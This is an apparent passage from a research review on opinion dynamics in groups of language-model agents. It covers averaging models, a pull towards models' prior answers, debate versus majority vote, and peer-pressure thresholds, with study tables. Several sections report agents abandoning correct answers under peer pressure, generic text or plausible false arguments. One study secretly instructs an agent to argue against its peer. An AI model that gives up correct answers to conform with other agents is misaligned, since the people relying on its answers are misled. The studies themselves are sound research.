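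Disagreement fell exponentially, and in 50 runs on Bitcoin the standard deviation of opinions dropped from about 0.4 to about 0.1. The DeGroot model predicts this exponential fall. It also predicts that the final opinion will be an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each agent's position in the network, but this prediction was inaccurate. Its typical error was 0.32, about a third of the scale. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

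The three starting positions were equally likely, so the average of 20 starting opinions usually lies near 0.5. A typical error of 0.32 therefore means that many groups ended well towards one side. In 150 further runs, Yazici and colleagues gave most agents the same starting opinion. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in the opposite direction.

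The speed of convergence nevertheless matched the DeGroot model. The model predicts how long disagreement takes to halve on any network, and the measured times closely followed the predicted curve. This suggests that the agents responded to their neighbours, although the prompts had told them how much weight to give their own opinions. When the researchers removed the numerical weights from the prompts, the final standard deviation doubled from 0.083 to 0.165.

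A weak pull towards a shared prior answer could explain why the bounded-confidence model accurately predicts how fast agents agree but not what they agree on. Suppose that in each round agents average their neighbours' opinions and then move 5% of the way towards the prior answer. After 80 rounds, the group's average would be less than 2% as far from that answer as it was at the start, since 0.95⁸⁰ is about 0.017. The speed of agreement would still depend mostly on the averaging. If averaging alone halved the agents' disagreement in 3.1 rounds, averaging with the pull would halve it in 2.5.

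Other groups also tend to end near the answer their model gives alone. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started with different evidence and positions, but the majority position after discussion generally matched the underlying model's direct answer in 65% to 76% of cases.

### The size of the pull in groups of 30

Probine and colleagues measured the pull in larger groups by adding it to the classical models. Their full formula, leaving aside the weighting by distance, is

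xᵢ(t+1) = s xᵢ(t) + n x̄ᵢ(t) + a xᵢ(0) + λb

where x̄ᵢ is the average opinion of agent i's neighbours and the four weights s, n, a and λ add up to 1. The bias term λb pulls all agents towards the same opinion b, which the researchers estimated from the discussions. They did not ask the models for their prior answers.

The agents ran on small open models from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. Before each post, an agent read up to ten posts from its neighbours. For each combination of model and topic, the researchers fitted the formulas to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. The table gives the fitted weights, with opinions on a scale from -1 to 1. The last two columns compare the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with a bias term, to the plain DeGroot model on the test discussions. The mean error measures how far off the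 forecasts were for the group's average opinion, and the variance error does the same for the spread of opinions.

| Model and topic | Pull λ | Target b | Neighbours n | Anchoring a | Change in mean error | Change in variance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −14% | +15% |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −24% | +7% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −85% | +14% |
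| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −81% | +14% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −82% | +5% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −88% | +5% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −56% | +17% |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −66% | +15% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −60% | +21% |

The bias term reduced the mean error in all nine cases, by up to 88%. For Llama agents discussing gun control, the largest error in the forecast average fell from 0.42 to 0.11, or from 21% to 5% of the scale. Neither anchoring to the starting opinion nor weighting neighbours by distance improved the forecasts much. In a further test with 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines, the bias term again reduced the mean error by 88%.

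Information about the neighbours did little to improve the predictions. In all nine cases, a formula with only the agent's current opinion, its starting opinion and the bias term had a mean error within 5% of that of the formula that also included neighbours, and sometimes its error was slightly lower. Someone forecasting a group's average opinion could therefore have almost ignored who was talking to whom.

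With these weights, a threshold would be unlikely to keep agents apart for long. If the neighbours had no influence, the share of any starting gap that remained would be a/(a + λ), which is at most 12%.

Adding the bias term raised the variance error in all nine cases, by 5% to 21%, though Probine and colleagues describe it as relatively unchanged. Whether a group unites or splits depends on its spread, so the model with a bias term is better at forecasting where the group goes than whether it stays together. Its forecasts of spread may be worse because the fitted formulas contain no randomness, so a shared pull makes the predicted opinions bunch together while real posts keep varying.

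Probine and colleagues also warn against reading the bias term b directly as the model's own opinion, because it may reflect the prompts, alignment training, the language people typically use about a topic and the method for scoring opinions. Two details of the experiment strengthen this warning. The researchers scored agents that had not yet posted by the wording of their prompts, so some of the early drift may come from the switch from prompts to posts. And all nine targets lie on the positive side of the scale, which could mean that the models favour all three statements or that the scoring method rates posts too high.

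### Drift without peers, and rival explanations

Researchers can observe the pull more directly by letting agents revise their answers alone. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents personas and opinions on four political questions, using three small open models. The opinion scale ran from -1 to 1. In the solo runs, each agent saw only its own previous text. The variance of opinions fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between the first and second rounds, then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 for the remaining eight.

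A constant pull with no anchoring would have kept reducing the variance towards zero. The standard deviation settled at about 75% of its starting value, so if anchoring stopped the fall, it must have been about three times as strong as the pull. That is far more anchoring than Probine and colleagues found, and enough for a threshold to matter. Only the first-round prompts told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so some of the fall may reflect milder wording rather than a change of view.

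When the same agents could read one another's texts, their opinions converged much further. Variance fell by an average of 70% to 86%, depending on the network, compared with 44% for agents working alone. The groups also became more extreme on average, while the solo agents became more moderate. Exposure to peers therefore changed the direction of the drift as well as strengthening convergence.

The pull is not the best description of every language model. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, fitted several rules, including bounded confidence, to groups of ten agents discussing subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. A drift towards one shared opinion fitted best only for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Bounded confidence did not fit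 best for any of the six language models tested.

A good fit to the Friedkin-Johnsen model doesn't rule out a pull towards the language model's own answer, though. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, agents without peers keep their starting opinions, but Claude Opus 5 agents converged about as much without discussion as with it. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted formulas with no term for this pull, and estimated that agents gave more than 80% of the weight to their peers and the rest to their initial opinions. If the peers' average lies near the language model's own answer, such a formula has to attribute any drift towards that answer to the peers.

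### Which questions produce a pull

Yang proposes a test that doesn't require fitting a rule to every round. The experimenter starts groups at several average opinions, lets each group exchange answers, and plots the final averages against the starting ones. The slope of the best-fitting line shows how much the starting opinions still matter. The bias is how far the groups' averages shift, on average. Agents that only average one another's opinions symmetrically give a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. If the model's prior answer alone determines the outcome, the slope is 0.

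The slope follows from the balance between pull and anchoring. If m₀ is a group's starting average and peer influence preserves the average, the group comes to rest at

m* = (λp + a m₀) / (λ + a)

The slope is therefore a/(a + λ), the same ratio that gave the lasting gap between two agents. With a = 0.04 and λ = 0.2, a sixth of the difference between two groups' starting averages would remain.

Yang ran this test on four models with six claims, using a scale from 0 to 100. Four claims were debatable (on remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food), and two were false (that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat). For Claude groups discussing the flat Earth, the slope was -0.07, so the prior answer should determine the outcome almost completely. Claude's prior answer was about 2 and the mean starting average was about 48, so the predicted shift was -46 points,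 and the measured shift was -46.2.

But an answer near 2 is almost at the end of the scale, where agents might gather for reasons unrelated to the prior answer. Yang therefore added three numerical facts with answers well inside the scale: the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (71), of the human body that is water (60) and of air that is oxygen (21). If groups that start at 15 rise to 71 and groups that start at 90 fall to 71, the end of the scale cannot be the cause.

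| Model | Largest shift on a debatable claim | Shift on vaccines | Shift on flat Earth | Slope, Earth's water | Slope, body's water | Slope, oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | −28.3 | −46.2 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | −26.6 | −46.1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | −6.5 | −18.4 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
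| Qwen3.7 Max | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On debatable claims, no group's average shifted by more than 1.5 points. On facts, the result depended on the model. Qwen groups ended at the prior answer on all three numerical questions, whatever their starting average, and Claude and GPT groups ended close to it on two. Gemini groups stayed close to their starting average throughout, including on the claim that the Earth is flat.

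Agents that never move produce a slope of 1 and no bias, so a slope near 1 is not enough to show what Yang describes as genuine averaging. The test can detect a prior pull, but showing that the agents influenced one another requires measuring the group's final spread. The slope also depends on the length of the exchange. Without anchoring, a pull of 0.2 leaves a slope of 0.41 after four rounds and almost 0 after 20.

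The small shifts on debatable claims seem to conflict with the strong pull that Probine and colleagues found. The topics may explain part of the difference, since the causes of climate change and the safety of vaccines are largely settled questions. But gun control is not settled, and the fitted pull there was between 0.17 and 0.29. Yang also tested leading models of 2026, while Probine and colleagues used much smaller ones. In addition, Yang's agents gave their opinions as numbers, which avoids the problems of scoring text. A forecast that leaves out the prior pull may therefore be adequate for large recent models on a debatable question, but it could be badly wrong for a factual question.

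### Groups that leave their starting range

No classical averaging rule can take a group outside its starting range, but a pull towards a point beyond that range can.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for such escapes in groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for the five diseases it considered most likely. It then revised them over five rounds, reading one neighbour's answer and explanation each time. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models. In one Llama run, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

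The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. It rose more than 0.02 above the range in about 75% of runs with each model. Chance alone could produce the smaller rises. Each run has three starting values and 15 later ones, so if all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would come from a later round 83% of the time.

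To explain the larger escapes, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that attracts it regardless of its neighbour. This is a prior pull with a separate target for each agent, which need not be the agent's starting opinion. They fitted the rule to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. For Llama, the hidden anchors explained 44% of the variation in those changes on average, against about 5% for the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models. For Qwen they did no better than the classical models, and for gpt-oss they did much worse. The estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's hidden anchors usually lay far outside the starting range.

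These targets cannot just be the models' prior answers. The agents had no assigned opinions and gave their first answers alone, so their prior answers were already within the starting range. Something in the later rounds must have moved the agents outside that range. Being asked to reconsider may make Llama more confident, or agents may treat a neighbour's matching diagnosis as additional evidence. If two agents start from even odds and independent evidence leads each to think a diagnosis is 60% likely, combining their evidence gives 69%. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking the same agents to reconsider without showing them a neighbour's answers.

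## Answers that have no halfway point

In the models so far, two agents can meet in the middle, but most questions people give to groups of AI agents don't allow this. If one agent picks option A on a medical exam and another picks option B, no option lies between them. The midpoint between two numerical answers isn't always useful either. Two agents that answer 12 and 20 to an arithmetic problem could both move to 16, but 16 would be right only by luck.

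The simplest distance between answers with no halfway point is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the tolerance threshold d is 1 or less, agents respond only to peers that already agree with them, and nothing changes. If d is above 1, every agent can influence every other. No value of d lets an agent respond to some dissenting peers and ignore others. An agent also cannot move a fifth of the way from A to B, so the step size μ can only be the probability that it adopts the other agent's answer.

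### Copying and majority-following

When every peer is within the confidence bound, the outcome depends on how agents choose among the answers they see. Suppose three of five agents answer A and two answer B.

One possible rule is random copying, which mathematicians call the voter model. Two agents meet at random, and a coin toss decides which of them adopts the other's answer. Let k be the number of agents answering A, and q the probability that the two agents disagree. If they agree, k doesn't change. If they disagree, k is equally likely to rise or fall by 1, so

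expected k after the meeting = k + q(½ × 1 − ½ × 1) = k

The expected share of A therefore stays at 0.6, however many times the agents meet. Changes stop only when all five agents give the same answer, and the share of A is then either 1 or 0. If the agents all end on A with probability P, the expected final share is P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0, or P. This must equal 0.6, so they all end on A in 60% of runs and on B in 40%. They take about 12 meetings on average to agree.

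When agents follow the majority, each switches to the answer most of the group holds, so all five always answer A after one round.

Now suppose A is correct. A majority vote on the first answers always returns A. If all five agents then copy simultaneously, each repeating an answer drawn at random from the five (its own included), the expected number of correct agents is still three. But a vote after that round returns A in only 68% of runs, and the figure falls towards 60% as further rounds bring the group closer to unanimity.

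These rules would have different measurable effects on accuracy over many questions. With copying, the average accuracy of individual agents stays constant and the accuracy of the vote moves towards that average. With majority-following, the accuracy of the vote stays constant and the accuracy of individual agents moves to match it.

### Ways to restore a distance

Deffuant and colleagues, who introduced the pairwise model, also tried it on answers without a midpoint. They gave each agent yes-or-no opinions on 13 subjects and measured the distance between two agents by the number of subjects on which they differed. Two agents could interact if they differed on fewer than d subjects. For each subject on which they differed, one of the two, chosen at random, then adopted the other's opinion with probability μ.

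With 1,000 agents, Weisbuch and colleagues found about 500 small clusters when d was 2 and between two and seven sizeable ones when d was 3. When d was between 4 and 7, more than 99.5% of the agents ended in one cluster. This change is much sharper than on a continuous scale, where clusters disappear one or two at a time as d grows. One likely reason is that the number of possible partners rises quickly with d. If the strings start out random, an agent has about two others within reach when d is 2, 11 when d is 3 and 46 when d is 4. The clusters that survived differed on about six of the 13 subjects, roughly as many as two random strings would, so they were not opposites.

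Strings make the threshold meaningful again, but only for agents that compare their positions on many subjects. AI agents usually debate one question at a time and don't see one another's answers to the rest. A string for one question has a single digit, so d again either lets agents with different answers influence each other or prevents it. The digits could instead encode the steps of a solution, but agents that copied steps from each other might produce a solution that makes no sense.

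Probabilities give a distance between two agents on a single question. If one agent gives A a 60% chance and B 40%, and another gives them 20% and 80%, the two are 0.4 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and their midpoint is 40% and 60%. But in most designs, agents see their peers' answers, not the underlying probabilities. The probabilities also tend to be close to 0% or 100% once an agent has answered. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured them for two open models by having each name an option without reasoning first. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 46% when it had seen only the question, and 93% after it had stated its answer. For Inkling, the average rose from 78% to 99%. Two agents that each put 95% on different options are at least 0.9 apart, so the distance is again usually close to 0 or 1.

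Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, suggest comparing written answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program could then treat two answers as agreeing if their embeddings are close enough. This works for essays and summaries, which have no options to count. But texts that differ by one word, such as "guilty" and "not guilty", can support opposite conclusions, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may look quite different. The midpoint between two embeddings also need not correspond to any sentence an agent could write.

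### Debate compared with a vote

The standard form of answer exchange comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023. They and others reported that debate gave more accurate answers than a majority vote.

Choi and colleagues found that such an advantage for debate over a vote can come from the way a program extracts the final answer from each agent's text. They ran the design on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75% and a vote on the first answers scored 67%. When they told the agents to state their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and the vote scored 94%.

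Their main experiment compared votes before and after debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. The formal logic and professional medicine benchmarks use exam questions, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA test everyday reasoning, and HH-RLHF tests whether the model can pick the more helpful or harmless of two replies.

| Benchmark | One agent alone | Average agent, round 1 | Average agent, round 5 | Vote without debate | Vote after round 5 |
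|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 54 | 49 | 99 | 67 |
| GSM8K | 87 | 77 | 73 | 94 | 83 |
| Formal logic | 49 | 49 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| Professional medicine | 79 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 81 |
| HellaSwag | 79 | 79 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| HH-RLHF | 48 | 46 | 46 | 49 | 51 |

Across all seven benchmarks, the vote's accuracy fell from 77% without debate to 71% after five rounds for Qwen, and from 72% to 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, GSM8K and formal logic. Voting had given the largest gains over a single agent on the two sets of mathematics problems, and debate removed much of that gain. Random copying would lower the vote's accuracy in this way, whereas majority-following would leave it unchanged.

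The arithmetic results also show that debate did not always bring the agents to agreement. If the agents had agreed on every problem, the vote would have been exactly as accurate as the average agent. After five rounds, it was still 18 points more accurate. If both accuracy figures describe the same runs, the agents must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the problems.

To explain why debate didn't help, Choi and colleagues model each agent as keeping a tally for every possible answer. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to its tally, then adds one for each answer it sees in the group, including its own. Suppose all five agents start with tallies of 3 for A and 2 for B. Each of the five answers is then A with probability 0.6, so on average an agent adds 3 to A and 2 to B. Its new tallies would be 6 and 4, which still give A a probability of 0.6.

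Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The proof requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another but can fail when agents are connected in a ring or a line. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* likens the process to Pólya's urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

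The share of agents answering A under random copying is also a martingale, but copying continues until everyone agrees. In the tally model, the first round doubles an agent's total while the tenth adds only a tenth to it, so beliefs settle somewhere between 0 and 1 and the agents keep giving different answers. A constant expected accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether a group agrees.

The data support the martingale over single steps. Choi and colleagues reran the next round of formal logic debates five times from the same point, and average accuracy moved by at most 2.3 percentage points. The support is weaker over longer stretches, since Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% in five rounds. On arithmetic, accuracy was 81% for one agent alone but 54% for the average agent in round 1. If round 1 follows the first exchange, as the paper's notation implies, that exchange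 lowered accuracy substantially.

The theorem assumes that right and wrong answers add equally to the tally, so it cannot show whether agents evaluate one another's arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer an underlying concept and debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. Even the tally model predicts improvement if correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves this for agents that weight answers by confidence, provided that confidence correlates with correctness.

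Choi and colleagues tested the effect of such a bias by preventing agents from changing a correct answer once they had given it. The vote's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, but this method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. A realistic alternative, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, reached 76%, slightly below the 77% for a vote with no debate.

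### Following the count or checking the argument

An agent that switches to a peer's answer may have checked the peer's reasoning, followed the majority or just answered differently when asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these cases using five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The agents all gave the same first answer to 79% of the questions. On the rest, where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

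Agents changed their answers 37% of the time without seeing any peers, 47% after seeing peers' answers and 51% after also seeing their reasoning. Much of the switching therefore came from the agents' own instability rather than peer influence. The rate without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark.

If agents adopted peers' answers because they had checked the reasoning, most of their switches should correct errors. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer in the first two conditions but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Only 30% of these switches corrected an error, while 34% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 36% replaced one wrong answer with another. These agents may not be typical, because they had already resisted answers shown without reasoning.

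In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The table compares the accuracy of GPT-4o agents with what simple rules would give.

| Correct peers | Copying a random peer | Following the majority of peers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0% | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | tie | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 100% | 89.2% |

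GPT-4o's accuracy rises with the number of correct peers, more steeply than if it copied a peer at random but less steeply than if it always followed the majority. When one peer was right and three were wrong, GPT-4o seldom gave the correct answer.

However, correctness did affect whether agents switched answers. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support. Of those that were wrong and had a correct peer, 33% adopted the right answer, while 24% of those that were right adopted a wrong one. The agents had seen only their peers' answers, so they must have drawn on their own knowledge. When agents also read their peers' reasoning, both figures rose by about eight percentage points and the difference barely changed.

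The text accompanying a wrong answer also affected how often agents adopted it. In 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78% when the peer added generic text that didn't solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. An agent that checked arguments should not have been persuaded by the generic text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closer to this standard. It adopted wrong answers 24% of the time when the peer simply asserted they were correct and 12% when the peer added generic text, but 37% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument.

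The group's final vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, although reading the reasoning used 57% more text.

On questions without a correct answer, newer models rarely switch answers. Qian had groups of two or three agents debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, the agent was told to use a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. It then replied and reported how much it agreed with its peer and which option it now held.

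The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions but only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet agents in pairs changed their option in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on the group, and agents in all groups ended with their original option in 92% to 97% of cases. An experimenter who measures agreement by the tone of a discussion could therefore conclude that a group had united or split even though every agent kept its answer.

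This stability may partly reflect agents that held the same option from the start. To test whether opposition would move them, Qian secretly instructed one agent in each mixed pair to argue against its peer's main conclusion. The peers changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. However, Qwen's endorsement of its earlier written position fell from 6.8 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A continuous measure can therefore detect influence that doesn't change which option an agent chooses.

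In pairs of GPT-5.6 models, every agent that strongly agreed with a peer's objection also changed its option, though this happened in only 35 sampled turns. One agent switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it had overlooked in its own reasoning. The agent seems to have responded to the argument, but agents write their agreement and their new answer together, so the agreement may not have caused the switch.

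### A threshold in numbers of peers

Agents that follow the count can have a threshold of their own, which is the share of peers that must disagree before an agent switches its answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured this threshold for Gemini 1.5 Flash with 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI. They told the model its supposed earlier answer and the percentage of its ten peers that disagreed, then asked for a final answer. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 and repeated each case 30 times.

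The chance that an agent switched its answer followed an S-shaped curve, staying low under slight dissent and then rising steeply. On green energy, half the agents switched when, on average, about 74% of their peers disagreed, but this threshold depended on the question and the direction of the switch. It was 63% for giving up a positive feeling about green energy and 93% for adopting one. Questions about values showed the opposite pattern, with a threshold of 85% for switching from yes to no and 63% for switching from no to yes. GPT-4o-mini had a much lower threshold, around 40% to 50%.

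With a distance threshold, an agent responds only to peers whose opinions are within d of its own, so adding a hundred more peers with the same distant opinion changes nothing. With a peer-share threshold, an agent moves only when enough of its peers disagree with it, so one dissenter may have no effect, however close its view, while eight out of ten change the agent's answer. An experimenter can distinguish the two by varying the number of dissenting peers while keeping their answer fixed. The peer-share threshold better fits the Gemma agents that kept their answers in debates about the Ship of Theseus until they learned how many neighbours disagreed.

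In the earlier example of five agents, the outcome depends on this threshold. Each agent answering A sees two of its four peers disagree, or 50%, and each agent answering B sees three, or 75%. If the threshold is 70%, the B agents switch and the group agrees on A. If it is 80%, nobody switches and the split is permanent, even though distance between answers plays no role. If it is 45% and everyone updates simultaneously, all five switch, leaving two for A and three for B, and they all switch again in every later round.

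Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also ran groups of 100 Gemini agents, so we can check whether thresholds measured on single agents predict a group's outcome. They asked agents whether their feeling about green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. Single agents switched from yes to no at 55% dissent and from no to yes at 95%.

When 20 agents started with no, 80 started with yes and everyone could see everyone, each agent in the minority faced 81% dissent, which is below its threshold of 95%. Each agent in the majority faced 20%, below its threshold of 55%. The thresholds therefore predict a lasting split, and none of the ten runs reached consensus. When 20 agents started with yes and 80 with no, each agent in the minority again faced 81% dissent, but this was above its threshold of 55%. All ten runs reached consensus on no.

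A minority that survives when every agent sees all the others can disappear in a sparser network. On a lattice where each agent had 19 contacts, groups in which 20 agents started with the answer "no" reached consensus in every run, after about five rounds. Probably one or two of those 20 agents happened to have almost no allies among their contacts and so faced about 95% dissent. When they switched, the rest of the 20 faced more dissent.

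### Agreeing on a name

Some groups have to agree on an answer when no answer is better than another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with 24 copies of a model. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

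Groups running on each of the four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on one letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged. The consensus is unsurprising, since all letters are equally far apart and matching earns points, but which letter won is more informative. If agents had copied one another without bias, each letter should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others.

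Bias in the agents' first choices cannot fully explain this. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between the letters Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting and 48.7% in their second, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance. By the third meeting, they picked it 56.3% of the time. Agents reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved, and later meetings amplified this difference. Asking each agent alone for its answer before the meetings would not have revealed the bias that decided the outcome.

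The preferred letter was also harder to displace. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The 74% for Gemini is the share of dissent that one agent must see before it switches, so it isn't comparable with these figures. A few committed agents can gradually convert a group even if no agent sees a majority against its own answer, because each agent they convert then influences others.

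## Why some groups stay split

Bounded confidence is only one possible reason that AI agents stay split on a question with a halfway point. The prompt may have instructed them to dismiss opposing views, or an assigned character may tie each agent to its starting opinion. Some models also hardly respond to a group's arguments, such as the three whose six-agent groups stayed apart in Yang's experiments.

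### Cutoffs that come from the instructions

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a split created by instruction. Ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 claims with known answers, such as that global warming is a conspiracy, in 100 meetings between random pairs. In each meeting, one agent wrote a post, the other reacted, and a separate model scored the reaction from -2 to 2. Two agents started at each of the five points, so the starting standard deviation was 1.49.

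In some runs, the prompt also described a confirmation bias. The weak version included the words "more likely to believe information that supports your beliefs", and the strong version included "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The table shows the average standard deviation at the end of the runs.

| Wording of the claim | No instruction | Weak instruction | Strong instruction |
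|---|---|---|---|
| False version | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| True version | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.52 |

Chuang and colleagues describe the result as fragmentation, but a standard deviation doesn't show how many clusters there are. Two equal camps at -1.41 and 1.41 have the same standard deviation as agents spread evenly over all five points. With the strong instruction and the true wording, the standard deviation barely changed from start to finish, so many agents may have kept their opinions. If they had followed a tolerance threshold, agents with neighbouring opinions would still have merged.

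Yang repeated the comparison with five leading models of 2026, using the two communities described earlier. With the instruction, the gap between the communities ended at 102% to 109% of its original size, compared with 38% to 55% without it. The instruction kept the gap from narrowing in all five models.

Yang's theory equates a frozen gap with bounded confidence, but the gap would also freeze if the agents ignored everyone, even those with similar answers. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to check whether agents within each community still moved towards one another. Neither explains why the gap widened slightly.

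In another experiment, the program that ran the agents imposed the cutoff. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether Llama agents could reproduce the Hegselmann-Krause model in a debate about free markets and planned economies. At each step, the program showed an agent only the posts of agents within the threshold and told it to consider each equally. The agents never saw posts from outside the threshold, so they had no chance to ignore them. The experiment therefore tests whether language models can average a set of posts, and the good fit that Probine and colleagues cite in support of a threshold is not evidence that the agents have one.

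The agents only roughly followed the model's averaging rule. Their answers typically differed from the reference model's by about 1 point on a scale from -5 to 5, a tenth of its width. At the widest threshold tested (45% of the scale), always answering 0 would have matched the reference model at least as closely as the agents did in every network.

Ju and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt can alter such simulations, but the extra errors they found after rewording one question came from the measurement. A model used that question to read a number off each agent's finished text, and the agents' own instructions stayed the same. After the rewording, the share of answers whose sign differed from the reference model's rose from 11.8% to 44.0% in a fully connected network, and from 13% to 28% on average across the four network densities they tested. Removing line breaks and apostrophes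 from all the prompts had little effect. The average error stayed at 11% for Llama 2 and rose from 9% to 12% for Llama 3.

### Six models under one protocol

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues built no cutoff into their ten-agent discussions of subsidies for electric cars. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as "a rural mechanic skeptical of EV practicality and cost". The agents' starting opinions were evenly spaced from -0.8 to 0.8 on a scale from -1 to 1. In each round, every agent read all the statements from the previous round, wrote a new one and then answered a survey.

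The survey has six statements, three in favour of subsidies and three against, which the agent rates from 1 to 7. To calculate the agent's opinion, the program subtracts 4 from each rating, reverses the sign for the statements against subsidies, takes a weighted average and divides it by 3. With equal weights, an agent that gives 6 to the statements in favour and 3 to those against scores 0.5, and one that gives 7 to every statement scores 0. Agreeing equally with every statement therefore doesn't count as an opinion for or against subsidies.

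The table gives the standard deviation of opinions after 20 rounds. It was 0.47 at the start.

| Model | Full discussion | No discussion | Chosen peers only | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
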